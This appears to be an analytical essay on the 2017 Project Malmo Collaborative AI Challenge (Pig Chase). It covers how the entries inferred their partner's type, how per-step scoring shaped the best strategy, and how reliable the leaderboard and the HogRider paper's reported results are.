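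In the organisers' post *Presenting the winners of the Project Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge*, Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche (2017) wrote that one of the biggest problems in the field is getting an agent to adjust to new information while it is acting. They argued that the contest forced teams to solve this problem because it paired their agents with partners "of unknown character and goals". In the same post, Katja Hofmann, who led the project, said the task showed whether an agent could work out "whether to collaborate and how to collaborate successfully".

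The agent did not know its partner's type at the start of a round, had at most 25 steps to infer it, and received unreliable reports of the partner's moves. Suppose that only one move is on the shortest path to the pig, and that wrong reports are split evenly between the other two moves. A Focused partner then appears to make the expected move 75% of the time and a Random one 33% of the time. An agent that starts out 75% sure its partner is Focused becomes 87% sure after one expected move. After one unexpected move it is 53% sure, and after two it is 30% sure. With accurate reports, a single unexpected move would have proved that the partner was Random. An agent that ignored its partner's moves, or believed every report, would have made serious mistakes.

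The agent did not know its partner's type at the start of each round, but its developers knew both types, could read the code for both in the sample files, and could train with either for as long as they liked. The contest therefore tested whether an agent could recognise which of two known kinds of partner it had, not whether it could work with a kind it had never met, as a promise to work with any collaborator implies. Xiong and colleagues left for future work the case in which agents know nothing of each other beforehand, with no predefined types and no known distribution over them. Hofmann's slides from the following year also listed "new opponents" as a next step.

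Scripted partners were easy to run, gave every team the same test, and kept a team's score from depending on who else had entered. Human partners would have been slow and hard to recruit. Cross-play between entries, however, looks feasible even in 2017, because Microsoft required every team to hand in working code. Xiong and colleagues report 81 teams. If all of them had submitted an agent, there would have been 3,240 pairs, and playing 100 games per pair at five seconds a game would have taken about 19 days on one computer, or about one day on 19 computers. Some of those agents would have headed for the exit on purpose, or left when their partner was slow, and a good entry would have had to deal with them.

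*The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition* (2019) describes the next contest on the platform, which included Mob Chase, a version of Pig Chase for two or more agents. A capture earned 1 point and the exit earned 0.2, the same five-to-one ratio as in Pig Chase. Hofmann's slides show Mob Chase pens in several shapes, whereas Pig Chase had only one. They also show a plan to invite the top 32 teams to a live final tournament of multi-agent games.

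### When hunting paid

Step costs raise the belief threshold above the 0.2 that the payoff matrix gives. Suppose that a hunt with a Focused partner takes 8 steps, that a hunt with a Random partner never succeeds, that the agent never abandons a hunt once it has begun, and that the nearest exit is 3 steps away. The possible results are then

- hunting with a Focused partner: 25 − 8 = 17 points
- hunting with a Random partner: 0 − 25 = −25 points
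- leaving at once: 5 − 3 = 2 points.

If *q* is the probability that the partner is Focused, hunting is better when

17*q* − 25(1 − *q*) > 2,

which gives *q* > 27/42, or about 0.64. The threshold is more than three times the one in the payoff matrix, mainly because a failed hunt now loses 25 points instead of merely winning nothing. The actual chance of a Focused partner was 0.75, so an agent that knew only the mix should still have gone after the pig. It should have changed its mind quickly, though. In the example above, one unexpected move was enough to lower its confidence to 53%.

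Hunting was more worthwhile in real games than under these assumptions. A Random partner sometimes stands in a useful place by accident, and one hunter can catch a pig in an exit. If a quarter of the hunts with a Random partner succeeded in 8 steps, and the rest ran to the limit, the threshold would fall to about 0.52. A Random partner could also wander into an exit and end a hopeless hunt early, which would save the agent some of the 25 points. The length of the hunt and the distance to the exit also varied, and changed as the players moved.

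The most important assumption is that the agent never gives up the hunt. Suppose instead that it starts to hunt, knows its partner's type for certain after 4 steps, and leaves if the partner is Random, with the exit still 3 steps away. It then loses 2 points with a Random partner rather than 25, and the threshold falls to 4/19, or 0.21, almost back to its value under the payoff matrix. Pig Chase therefore rewarded agents that started hunting and recognised a useless partner early.

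### The evaluator and the leaderboard

Microsoft's repository included an evaluation program so that teams could measure their agents in the same way. A team supplied two versions of its agent, one after 100,000 training steps and one after 500,000, and the program scored both. The scores gave some indication of how quickly an agent learned and how well it played in the end. For a hand-written agent that did not learn, they would differ only by chance. The first 100,000 steps, equivalent to 4,000 full-length games, gave an agent little time to learn from scratch. Teams ran the program themselves and uploaded the results to a public leaderboard.

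The leaderboard ranked agents by points per step rather than points per game, as Microsoft's baseline entry makes clear. That entry paired two Random players, and its later score in Microsoft Research's published table is an average of −0.85 over a count of 2,109. Two Random players rarely catch a pig, so each should lose close to 25 points in a typical game, and −0.85 would be far too good an average per game. It is about what one would expect per step, since that average can hardly be worse than −1. If the evaluator played 100 games, a number that Xiong and colleagues mention, each game averaged about 21 steps and a loss of about 18 points.

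The choice of unit changes what an agent should do. When points per game are what counts, a step costs the 1 point that the game charges. When points per step are what counts, a step also has to earn as much as the agent's other steps, or it drags the average down. For an agent that averages 2.4 points per step, about the level of the best leaderboard results, each extra step costs 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 points. With the same assumptions as before, and no abandoned hunts, the three results become

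- hunting with a Focused partner: 25 − 8 × 3.4 = −2.2
- hunting with a Random partner: 0 − 25 × 3.4 = −85
- leaving at once: 5 − 3 × 3.4 = −5.2.

All three are negative because each of these games would lower the agent's average, and the agent should pick the one that lowers it least. Hunting is better if *q* exceeds 79.8/82.8, or about 0.96.

If every successful hunt took 8 steps, as assumed here, it would earn 17/8, or about 2.1 points per step, and no agent could average 2.4. The leading agents must have caught many pigs faster, so the calculation applies to one of their slower games. With these fixed lengths, the highest possible average is 1.96, for an agent that always knows its partner's type in advance. The threshold at that average is still 0.93. In general, if each step counts as a loss of *c* points, the threshold is (5 + 22*c*) / (25 + 17*c*).

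| Scoring | Cost of a step | Least chance of a Focused partner that justifies hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Points per game | 1 | 0.64 |
| Points per step, averaging 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Points per step, averaging 1.96 | 2.96 | 0.93 |
| Points per step, averaging 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.96 |

Simple strategies can rank in opposite orders under the two units. The next table uses the same lengths and the 75% share of Focused partners.

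| Strategy | Points per game | Steps per game | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| Always hunt to the end | 6.5 | 12.25 | 0.53 |
| Hunt, but leave a Random partner after 4 steps | 12.25 | 7.75 | 1.58 |
| Know the partner's type in advance | 13.25 | 6.75 | 1.96 |

An agent that always hunts earns more than three times as much per game as one that always walks out, yet it would have placed lower on the leaderboard. Under either scoring rule, an agent does much better if it can recognise its partner. If four steps are enough to do so, an agent that watches for that long earns most of what it would with perfect foresight.

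Scoring by the step also discouraged agents from waiting for a slow but willing partner. Suppose the partner is certainly trying to help and the exit is again 3 steps away. To maximize points per game, an agent should stay as long as the catch takes fewer than 23 steps in total. If it is maximizing points per step and averages 2.4, it should leave if the catch will take 9 steps or more. Microsoft's Focused partner always took the shortest path, so the problem seldom came up in the contest. People and unfamiliar programs are often slower, and an agent tuned to the leaderboard would abandon many of them in games where both players could still have won 25 points.

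### How the judges chose winners

Microsoft Research listed four criteria for judging entries: the originality of the solution, its performance in the game, the quality of the code, and public votes, cast as stars on GitHub, the website where teams stored their code. The judges, all employees of Microsoft or its affiliates, were to weight the four equally. If they marked each criterion out of 100, a team 20 points ahead on game performance could lose that whole lead by being 20 points behind on stars, which Roach describes as a measure of popularity. Besides the code, each team submitted a short written explanation of its approach and a video of one to three minutes.

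These criteria suited a contest meant to encourage research, since a new idea can be worth more than a slightly higher score, but they make the prizes a poor guide to which agent cooperated best. When Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche announced the winners, they mentioned consistently high game scores along with the novelty and creativity of the approaches. A judge could give an approach credit for originality because it looked likely to work with other partners, but the criteria didn't require anyone to test it with them.

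## How the contest entries worked

In each round of Pig Chase, an agent had to work out which of Microsoft's two scripts its partner was running and choose moves to suit. HogRider, from Nanyang Technological University, handled these tasks separately, keeping an explicit probability for each script and learning separate decisions for each. Village People, from Romania, trained a single neural network to do both. HelloJason, from mainland China, fed an estimate of the partner's type into a neural network, and Bacon Gulch, from the UK, planned its moves by simulating the rest of the game. Microsoft Research asked teams to explain their approach in at most 2,500 characters, but the HogRider and Village People teams also wrote papers with much fuller accounts.

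### HogRider's two tables

Xiong and colleagues built HogRider on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates a Q-value for every action in every situation. The Q-value is the number of points the agent can expect over the rest of the game if it takes that action. An agent with accurate Q-values can take the action with the highest Q-value.

The team first tried Q-learning without distinguishing between types of partner, and it worked poorly. In the previous section's example, a single table would give hunting to the end a value of 6.5 points, the average over both types, so the agent would hunt no matter which type of partner it had.

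HogRider has two tables, one from training games in which the partner was always Focused and one from games in which it was always Random. During a contest game, the agent estimates the probability that its partner is Random and acts on the matching table. The two tables form a toolbox of the kind Stone and colleagues recommended for ad hoc teamwork.

A table covering every situation would have been far too large to fill. The agent has six possible actions, because it can make each of the three moves at once or after a wait, usually of three seconds. With about 4 million situations, that makes 24 million entries. While playing the game, the team noticed that a player's strategy depends on distances more than on exact positions, so they reduced each situation to five facts:

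- whether one player could catch the pig where it stands, two could, or nobody could (3 values)
- the agent's distance from the pig (10 values)
- the partner's distance from the pig (10 values)
- the agent's distance from the nearest exit (8 values)
- the number of steps taken so far (25 values).

Multiplying these gives 60,000 situations. The team also replaced the three moves with two aims, chasing the pig and heading for the exit, and used a simple calculation to turn the chosen aim into a move. The agent can pursue either aim immediately or wait first, so there are four actions and 240,000 entries, about 1% of the original number.

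The shorter description leaves out which side of the pig the partner is coming from. This matters for cooperation because when two squares beside the pig are open, the players have to take one each. If the partner comes from the agent's own side, both players would head for the same square, yet the distances can be the same as when the partner comes from the far side. HogRider's table gives these two situations the same value.

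### Learning from a few thousand games

Q-learning usually starts from arbitrary values and corrects them through experience. Xiong and colleagues estimated that this would take millions of games, and each game in Minecraft lasted several seconds. They instead based the starting values on a decision tree of their own reasoning about the game.

For the Focused partner, the tree first branches on whether the players could catch the pig where it stands. If they couldn't, waiting for it to move gets a high estimate and chasing it immediately gets a low one. If they could, chasing generally gets the high estimate, because the pig may move away while the agent waits. The estimate for heading to the exit is the score the agent would get by leaving. The estimates depend on the steps remaining and on how often the pig moves, which the team had measured. The team used a similar tree to fill the table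 for the Random partner.

After each training game, the agent adjusted the entry for every decision it had made in that game:

new Q-value = (1 − α) × old Q-value + α × points collected from then on.

The learning rate α sets how much one game changes an entry in the table. If an entry is 10, the agent goes on to score 17 points, and α is 0.1, the new value is 10.7. Textbook Q-learning updates an entry using the table's own estimate for the next situation, whereas HogRider used the points it went on to score.

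The paper gives a training run of 3,000 games as an example. At 25 steps a game, the agent would make at most 75,000 decisions, so training could have changed no more than 31% of the entries in a table. The rest kept the values from the decision tree. Some of those entries are for situations that seldom or never occur in play, but HogRider was still largely a hand-written strategy that training had corrected in the situations that came up most often.

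The team also had to decide how the agent should experiment. Under the common ε-greedy rule, an agent takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. HogRider's scores fell early in training under this rule because most alternatives were worse than the decision tree's choices. Under the team's version, active-ε-greedy, the agent experiments only with actions worth at least half as much as the best one. If chasing is worth 16 points, waiting 10 and leaving 3, the agent will sometimes try waiting but never leaving. The drawback is that the agent may never try an action if its first estimate of that action's value is much too low.

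Xiong and colleagues tested both ideas with the Focused partner. The decision tree raised the average score by 10.9%. Active-ε-greedy scored 4.1% higher than an agent that never experimented and 6.7% higher than one using the ordinary rule, so ordinary experimentation was worse than none over a run of this length.

The team originally planned to use a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, but gave up the idea because they could not set a network's initial values by hand as they could with a table. They say a few other teams used deep Q-networks and did badly.

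### Updating the belief about the partner

At the start of a game, HogRider puts the chance of a Random partner at 0.25, the contest's figure. It revises this estimate after each of the partner's moves, such as when the game reports that the partner turned left although the shortest path to the pig was straight ahead.

A Focused partner would never turn left here, while a Random one does so a third of the time. As in Yoshida and colleagues' model, Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by the probability of the move:

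- Random: 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.083
- Focused: 0.75 × 0 = 0.

After rescaling, the agent assigns a probability of one to the partner being Random. No later move can change this, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. The simulator misreported about a quarter of the partner's moves, so plain Bayesian updating would soon misclassify many Focused partners as Random.

The team's first correction allows for these errors. It replaces the probability of the move with

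0.75 × P(move, given the type) + 0.25 × P(report, given an error).

The paper does not give the last term a number. If an erroneous report is equally likely to show any of the three moves, it is 1/3. The left turn then has a probability of 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.333 for a Random partner and 0 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.083 for a Focused one, and the calculation becomes

- Random: 0.25 × 0.333 = 0.083
- Focused: 0.75 × 0.083 = 0.063.

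Rescaled, the chance of a Random partner is 0.57. (The previous section's calculation came to 0.47, because it assumed that an error never shows the true move.)

Xiong and colleagues thought that a single wrong report could still move the belief too far, so they added a second correction. The update above amounts to multiplying the belief in Random by 2.29 and the belief in Focused by 0.57. The correction pulls such factors towards 1. A factor *x* of 1 or more becomes

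tanh(*x* − 1) + 1,

and a factor below 1 becomes

1 / [tanh(1/*x* − 1) + 1].

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so one move can at most double or halve a belief. In the example, 2.29 falls to 1.86 and 0.57 increases to 0.61. The beliefs become 0.25 × 1.86 = 0.464 for Random and 0.75 × 0.61 = 0.459 for Focused.

These add up to 0.92, so each must be divided by 0.92 to give a probability, which makes the chance of a Random partner 0.50. The paper's formula leaves out this step. Without it, an agent that tracked only the figure for Random would use 0.46.

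The next table continues the example, with the same assumption about errors and with rescaling after every move. A move is expected if a Focused partner would make it.

| Reported moves | Plain Bayes | Allowing for errors | Allowing for errors, then squashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One unexpected | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Two unexpected | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| One unexpected, then one expected | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

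### How well the update rules did

The team ran HogRider with each rule and recorded how often it identified its partner correctly and how many points it scored per step on average.

| Update rule | Focused partners identified | Random partners identified | Overall accuracy | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayes | 57.8% | 95.5% | 67.2% | 2.456 |
| Allowing for errors | 70.1% | 88.6% | 74.7% | 2.505 |
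| Allowing for errors, then squashing | 96.1% | 86.3% | 93.7% | 2.752 |

The paper does not label the two separate accuracies, but the overall figures match a 75:25 mix of partners only if the first is for Focused partners. On that reading, plain Bayes identified nearly every Random partner but mistook 42% of Focused partners for Random ones, as the worked example would suggest.

An agent that ignored its partner and always guessed Focused would be right 75% of the time, and neither of the first two rules did better than that.

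The last improvement, 19 percentage points, is surprisingly large. If the error model were accurate, Bayes' rule would already make the best use of the reports, and squashing could only lose information. The gain therefore suggests that the model was wrong. The errors may have come in runs, or the pig may have moved between the partner's decision and the agent's observation, making a sensible step look like a mistake. Squashing protects against problems like these by limiting the effect of any one report.

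The scores varied much less than the accuracies. Going from plain Bayes to the final rule raised accuracy by 39% but points per step by only 12%. The paper does not report how many games each row is based on. If the variances it reports are between games, then with 100 games per rule, the gap between 2.505 and 2.752 would be only about one standard error. The accuracy gain would be clear even with that few games.

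Xiong and colleagues also compared three ways of acting on the belief. Suppose the chance of a Random partner is 0.4, hunting is worth 17 points with a Focused partner and −25 with a Random one, and leaving is worth 2 with either.

- "Separate" compares the belief with a threshold and then uses one table as if the type were known. With a threshold of one half, the agent hunts. It averaged 2.752 points per step.
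- "Weighted" averages the two tables according to the belief. Hunting is worth 0.6 × 17 − 0.4 × 25 = 0.2, so the agent leaves. It averaged 2.527.
- "Mixed" picks a table at random according to the belief, so the agent hunts 60% of the time. It averaged 2.478.

Weighted should do best if the beliefs and Q-values are accurate and performance is measured in points per game. It came second, which suggests that at least one of these conditions was not met. The last one was not, because the tables estimate points per game while the team reported points per step.

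Finally, the team invited ten PhD students from their university to play Pig Chase. The students averaged 2.149 points per step, so HogRider's 2.752 was 28% higher. The students played in the agent's place, never as its partners, so the comparison provides no evidence about how HogRider would cooperate with a person. It also somewhat favored HogRider, which started each game with the exact mix of scripts and had trained with them for thousands of games. The paper does not report how much practice the students had or what they knew about their partner.

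### Village People: recognition inside a network

Because Minecraft was slow, Nica and colleagues wrote their own copy of Pig Chase. It only approximated the game's dynamics, but it could run 1,024 games at once in about two seconds. A typical experiment used about 10 million games, which took under six hours on the copy. At five seconds a game, Minecraft would have taken more than a year and a half.

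With so much practice available, the team could let the network learn its strategy through training. The network received the map as 18 grids, each 9 by 9. Three grids marked the kinds of ground, and five for each player and five for the pig encoded position and direction. Four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the grids, passed their output to two recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next. The network then gave a probability for each move.

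The network received no information that there were two kinds of partner, and it had no variable for the partner's type. It could store what it learned about the partner during a game only in its recurrent memory.

The team trained the network with REINFORCE, a method that makes a move more likely if the points that followed were better than some baseline and less likely if they were worse. The choice of baseline made a large difference. Nica and colleagues took all the games in a batch and averaged the points still to come at each step, so a move at step *t* got the weight

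points collected after step *t* − average points collected after step *t* in the batch,

with later points counting slightly less. Suppose games in the batch earn another 12 points on average after step 3 but only 1 point after step 20. A move that leads to 5 more points is then a poor one at step 3, with a weight of −7, and a good one at step 20, with a weight of +4. In a game that charges for every step and ends after 25, a single baseline for the whole game would have blurred this difference.

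The team also tried an actor-critic method, in which a second part of the network learns to estimate how good each situation is, and these estimates guide the training of the policy. This method scored about the same but needed more games. The best version kept the estimates only as an extra prediction task and did not use them to train the policy directly.

Nica and colleagues also trained the network to predict the next map, hoping it would learn to anticipate its partner's moves. Predicting the whole map slowed learning badly, so they had the network predict one randomly chosen value from it instead. In early trials, extra tasks of this kind helped with small batches and with agents that trained directly in Minecraft, but they made no difference with batches of 1,024 games. Given enough games, the score alone seems to have taught the network what it needed to know about the two scripts.

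Village People held the probability of each move between 0.1 and 0.9 during training to keep its agent experimenting. HogRider's designers had found unrestricted experimentation harmful, but they had a few thousand games and a good strategy that it could disrupt. Experimentation was less risky for Village People, which had millions of games and started with no strategy.

### Training with other mixes of partner

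A network trained on both scripts might have learned a compromise that was mediocre with each. To check this, Nica and colleagues trained identical agents with different shares of Focused partners: none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all. They then tested the agents with each script separately.

Agents trained with both scripts scored nearly as well with each as agents trained with that script alone. A small loss was unavoidable because an agent needs a few steps to identify its partner. A compromise policy would have done much worse with at least one of the scripts, so this is good evidence that the network had learned to tell them apart and respond accordingly. Agents without batch normalisation (a rescaling of signals inside the network) before the final layer did worse when the mix of scripts changed.

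The experiment varied how common each script was but never introduced a third script. It is still a useful test, because an agent could do well in the contest by relying on 75% of its partners being Focused, and these agents evidently did more than that. The HogRider paper reports no such test, although its agent started every game with a belief that matched the contest's mix of partners.

The team then trained the agent in the real game for another six hours. Its scores became steadier, but its average did not rise much. In Minecraft, the agent averaged 13.43 points per game with Focused partners and 0.42 with Random ones. Its overall average was 9.527, based on the mix of 70% Focused and 30% Random partners that Nica and colleagues used. An agent that never abandoned a hunt would lose heavily with Random partners, so this agent must usually have given up in time or made some catches alone.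 These scores are per game and cannot be compared with HogRider's, which are per step.

### HelloJason: choosing where to stand

HelloJason's agent chose which square to walk to and left the moves to a path-finding program. In *Hierarchical Double Deep Q-Network (HiDDeN)*, Li, Mo and Wu wrote that they wanted it to learn strategies such as flanking and ambushing. Trapping the pig often means reaching the square on its far side, which an agent can plan to do if it can choose that square as its goal. HogRider cannot choose a square this way because its only two aims are to chase and to leave.

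The agent has three parts. A neural network estimates the value of each possible goal in the current situation. A controller picks a goal using those estimates, and an A* program, adapted from Microsoft's Focused script, moves the agent there by the shortest path.

The controller also tracks the partner with a particle filter. The filter keeps a collection of guesses, gives more weight to those that fit the latest observations, and draws a new collection in which better guesses appear more often. Li and colleagues used the filter to turn noisy readings of the partner's behaviour into a list of probabilities, which they fed into the network along with the map. One network could therefore learn different values for different partners, whereas HogRider needed a table for each.

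The team relabelled its data to get more training examples from each game. For each step, they treated the square the agent had reached as the goal it had been pursuing at every earlier step. A game of 25 steps then yields 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 examples.

Li and colleagues reported that their agent performed poorly. They could not run Minecraft on the machine with the graphics processors, so they collected games on one computer and trained the network on another. The network therefore learned from situations that its own decisions had not produced, and it could not try out its new decisions and correct them. They blamed this mismatch for most of the poor performance.

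HelloJason's published comparison used only Focused partners. Their agent did better with this partner than a second Focused agent did, which is some evidence for choosing goals over simply following the pig. However, a test with one type of partner cannot show whether the particle filter helped. They also listed the choice between leaving and cornering the pig as something still to improve, and knowledge of the partner matters most for that choice.

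### Bacon Gulch: planning without a learned strategy

Bacon Gulch's agent searched for a good move during the game. Like HogRider, it used Bayes' rule to decide whether its partner was Focused or Random. If the partner seemed to be Random, the agent left the pen at once and took the small prize. Brill and Dancy (2018), who adopted the agent for their own research, describe how it worked in *Simulating Human-AI Collaboration with ACT-R and Project Malmo*.

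Otherwise it planned with a version of UCT (Upper Confidence bounds for Trees), a method that builds a tree of possible futures from the current position. The agent repeatedly follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well but also exploring those it has seldom tried. It then simulates the rest of the game with random moves and credits the final score to every move on the path. After many repetitions, it makes the move with the best results.

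The simulations include the pig's random movements, so a plan that works only if the pig stands still gets a low average score. Brill and Dancy considered Pig Chase small enough for this kind of search to work without a learning algorithm. The drawback is that the agent also has to simulate its partner, so its plans can only be as good as its assumptions about what the partner will do.

Brill and Dancy wanted to pair this agent with a simulated person. They were building one in ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thinking, and had no scores to report. Their first version assumed that its teammate was trying to catch the pig. If the teammate moved farther from the pig, the simulated person headed for the exit. It could easily abandon a teammate who was still cooperating, because a player may have to move away from the pig to get around an obstacle and reach its far side. Brill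 and Dancy suggested testing whether the simulated person should wait a few moves before giving up.

The approach used by the Danish Puppeteers, a prize-winning team from Denmark, is less clear. In their announcement of the winners, Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche link to the team's code but do not describe its agent. They quote Hofmann on three broad approaches among the entries (planning, deep neural networks and co-evolution) but do not say which teams used each one.

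### Four ways to represent a partner

| Entry | What it kept about its partner | How it used this |
|---|---|---|
| HogRider | The probability that the partner was Random | To choose between two tables of Q-values |
| Bacon Gulch | A judgement that the partner was Focused or Random | To plan a hunt or leave |
| HelloJason | A list of probabilities describing the partner's behaviour | As an input to the network that valued goals |
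| Village People | No explicit estimate, only the network's memory of the game so far | To set the probability of each move |

An explicit belief about a partner is easier to check. Xiong and colleagues could count how often HogRider's belief was wrong, then find and fix the fault in the update rule. Nica and colleagues could only infer from the scores that their network identified its partner, and if it had failed to, they would have had no single number to correct. But their network did not need anyone to measure how often the simulator misreported moves or to write down what each script would do.

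HogRider and Bacon Gulch could classify a partner as only one of two types. A partner might want to catch the pig but take the shortest path only some of the time, as a person might. If HogRider's update allows for errors but leaves out squashing, each expected move is evidence for Focused and each unexpected move is stronger evidence for Random. The two balance if the partner makes the expected move about 69% of the time. A partner who does so 60% of the time is clearly trying to help, but over a long enough game the agent's probability that the partner is Random would approach 1. The agent would then use a table it had learned with a partner who ignored the pig.

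Albrecht and colleagues propose testing whether the favoured type fits the observed moves. This could have revealed the mistake, since a truly Random partner makes the expected move only a third of the time, but HogRider's algorithm has no such test. Village People's network did not use a list of types, but it had trained only with the same two scripted partners, so its response to a hesitant helper would depend on how it happened to generalise from them.

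## What the contest results show about new partners

The data behind Microsoft Research's contest page still contain the leaderboard. More than 80 teams entered, but the leaderboard has only 34 runs, by 12 of the teams and the organisers. Each run has one score for the agent after 100,000 training steps and another after 500,000, with the variance of the points per step and the number of steps played. Teams chose which runs to upload, but CollaMind included six that did about as badly as two Random agents, and put "failed" in the names of three of them.

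These results are observational. HogRider and Village People differed in their learning methods, how long they trained, whether they trained in Minecraft or in a copy, and how much strategy their designers wrote by hand. We can't attribute a gap between their scores to any one of these differences.

### How far to trust the ranking

The table shows the best surviving 500,000-step result for five of the teams and for the organisers' baseline. The last column assumes each evaluation lasted 100 games.

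| Entry | Points per step | Standard error | Steps played | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Danish Puppeteers | 2.435 | 0.33 | 660 | 16.1 |
| HogRider | 2.196 | 0.31 | 704 | 15.5 |
| ParSys | 2.113 | 0.31 | 690 | 14.6 |
| Bacon Gulch | 1.681 | 0.31 | 548 | 9.2 |
| Village People | 1.318 | 0.25 | 789 | 10.4 |
| Two Random agents | −0.848 | 0.04 | 2,109 | −17.9 |

The standard error measures how much an average would vary by luck if the team repeated the evaluation. It is the square root of the variance divided by the number of steps, so for the Danish Puppeteers it is √(73.9 / 660), or 0.33. The gap between the first two teams is 0.24, and its standard error is √(0.33² + 0.31²), or about 0.46, so the gap could easily be luck. The larger gap of 0.75 between the Danish Puppeteers and Bacon Gulch is 1.7 standard errors, still below the two that researchers usually require.

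These estimates are rough because steps within a game are not independent. A typical game is a string of one-point losses followed by one large prize, so the true error could be larger or smaller than the formula gives. A better estimate would need the score of each game, which the leaderboard doesn't include.

The two scores from each run also suggest a lot of noise. One HogRider run scored 2.411 after 100,000 steps and 1.894 after 500,000, a drop more than twice the gap between the top two teams. Of the 34 runs, 21 scored higher at 500,000 steps and 13 scored lower. If each run's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least 21 would have risen about one time in nine.

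Teams could also upload several runs. The standard error is 0.31, so a team that evaluates the same agent four times and keeps the best result can expect to gain about 0.3 points per step from luck alone. HogRider and ParSys each have four preserved runs, and the Danish Puppeteers have one.

Some runs may not have used the same partners. AASMA, a Portuguese team, scored 1.248 in a run labelled "AASMA vs Astar" and 0.499 in one labelled "AASMA vs Default". If the labels mean what they seem to, the first agent met only the Focused partner, which uses the A* search algorithm, and the second met the contest's mix of partners. ParSys's best run also has "vs AStar" in its name. But teams wrote these labels themselves, so the labels are weak evidence of which partner an agent met.

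More games would have resolved much of this uncertainty. For a gap of 0.24 to equal two standard errors, each team would have needed about 1,500 games instead of 100. At five seconds a game, that would take only about two hours per team.

### What the scores reveal about play

Bacon Gulch scored more points per step than Village People but fewer per game. The difference per game is too small to trust, but the reversal illustrates how scoring per step favours an agent that ends games quickly. Village People's 10.4 points per game is close to the 9.5 that Nica and colleagues reported for the agent in their paper, which supports the assumption of 100 games.

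The variances also show roughly how many pigs each agent caught. A catch brings 24 or 25 points in one step, while any other step brings between −1 and 4, so nearly all the variance comes from catches. The top three teams caught the pig in 80 to 90 of their 100 games, Village People in about two thirds, and Bacon Gulch in just under half.

Bacon Gulch's games lasted only 5.5 steps on average, so most of those without a catch must have ended at an exit. Its agent was supposed to leave if the partner seemed to be Random, but only about 25% of partners should have been Random. If Bacon Gulch met the usual mix of partners, roughly a third or more of its games with a Focused partner ended without a catch, so the agent often left a partner who was trying to help. It may have misread these partners or calculated that the exit was more promising.

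### Discrepancies with the HogRider paper

Xiong and colleagues call HogRider the champion agent and report that it beat every other team by a significant margin. Their table of the top five teams differs from the preserved leaderboard in several ways.

| Team | Score in the paper | Preserved score after 100,000 steps | Preserved score after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HogRider | 2.752 | 1.740 | 2.196 |
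| The Danish Puppeteers | 2.435 | 2.189 | 2.435 |
| Bacon Gulch | 1.681 | 1.514 | 1.681 |
| Village People | 1.618 | 1.618 | 1.318 |
| AASMA | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.499 |

HogRider's score of 2.752 does not match any preserved run. Its highest preserved score in either column is the 2.411 mentioned above, which came from a different run than the one in this table. The paper also reports 2.752 for the best version of HogRider in its own experiments.

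The paper's other scores are 500,000-step results for the Danish Puppeteers and Bacon Gulch, and 100,000-step results for Village People and AASMA. The AASMA score is from the "vs Default" run, although the team's other two runs scored higher at both step counts. ParSys is missing from the paper's top five, but its score of 2.113 would put it third.

The leaderboard is incomplete. Its runs are numbered 1 to 39 in order of upload, but 22, 23, 28, 31 and 32 are missing. The runs on either side of these gaps all date from 22 May, the last day of the contest. The surviving data do not show what the missing runs were or why they are gone.

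The paper's variances also differ from the leaderboard's. For the Danish Puppeteers, the paper gives 2.88 without explaining how it was calculated, while the leaderboard gives 73.9. This affects the claim that HogRider's margin was significant. Its reported lead over the Danish Puppeteers, 0.317 points per step, is about 0.7 standard errors if the standard errors are like those on the leaderboard. It is about 1.4 if the paper's smaller variances are between games and there were 100 games. Even if HogRider did score 2.752, this would be weak evidence that it was the better agent.

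### Who won the prizes

There were two prizes, each with its own ranking. One was a place at Microsoft's AI Summer School in Cambridge, and the other was a grant of cloud computing worth up to $20,000. Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche list the winners:

| Place | Summer School | Computing grant |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bacon Gulch (UK) | HogRider (Singapore) |
| Second | Village People (Romania) | HelloJason (mainland China) and Bacon Gulch, tied |
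| Third | The Danish Puppeteers (Denmark) | The Danish Puppeteers and Village People, tied |
| Runner-up | AASMA (Portugal) | None |

The lists differ partly because the Microsoft Research rules allowed only team members from the European Economic Area or Switzerland to attend the Summer School. HogRider's absence from the Summer School list is therefore not evidence that the judges preferred the three teams on it.

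Game score was one of four equally weighted criteria, and it seems to have had little influence on the ranking by itself. HelloJason tied for second place in the grant ranking with preserved 500,000-step scores of −0.160 and −0.890, the lower of which is about what two Random agents achieved. An agent that ignored its partner and walked to an exit three steps away would have scored 0.67. The Danish Puppeteers had the highest preserved 500,000-step score but finished behind HelloJason, and ParSys won nothing. The judges may have had good reasons for ranking HelloJason so high, since its design was original and Li and colleagues were frank about why it performed badly. But a prize in this contest is not evidence that an agent cooperated well, even with Microsoft's own scripted agents.

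### Was any approach better?

Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche concluded that no approach was clearly superior and that many approaches achieved very similar scores. This fairly describes the top of the leaderboard, where chance could explain the order of the leading teams. The similar scores don't show that the leading approaches were equally good, because 100 games were too few to reveal a moderate difference between them.

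Further down the rankings, the differences are too large to be noise. RoyalPuzzle labelled both of its runs as Q-learning and scored −0.213 and −0.531. HogRider also used a form of Q-learning, and its lowest preserved 500,000-step score was 1.669. The name of a learning method is therefore a poor guide to how well an entry played. The gap fits what Xiong and colleagues found with plain Q-learning, although RoyalPuzzle's labels don't show which of HogRider's additions its agent lacked.

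### The test that was missing

The evaluation used only Microsoft's two published scripts, though an entrant could reasonably have expected a wider test. In the contest repository, *Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge*, Microsoft told people trying the game that different collaborators might behave differently, and asked whether an agent could learn to play with a copy of itself. Li and colleagues wrote that their agent would face "multiple kinds of cooperators".

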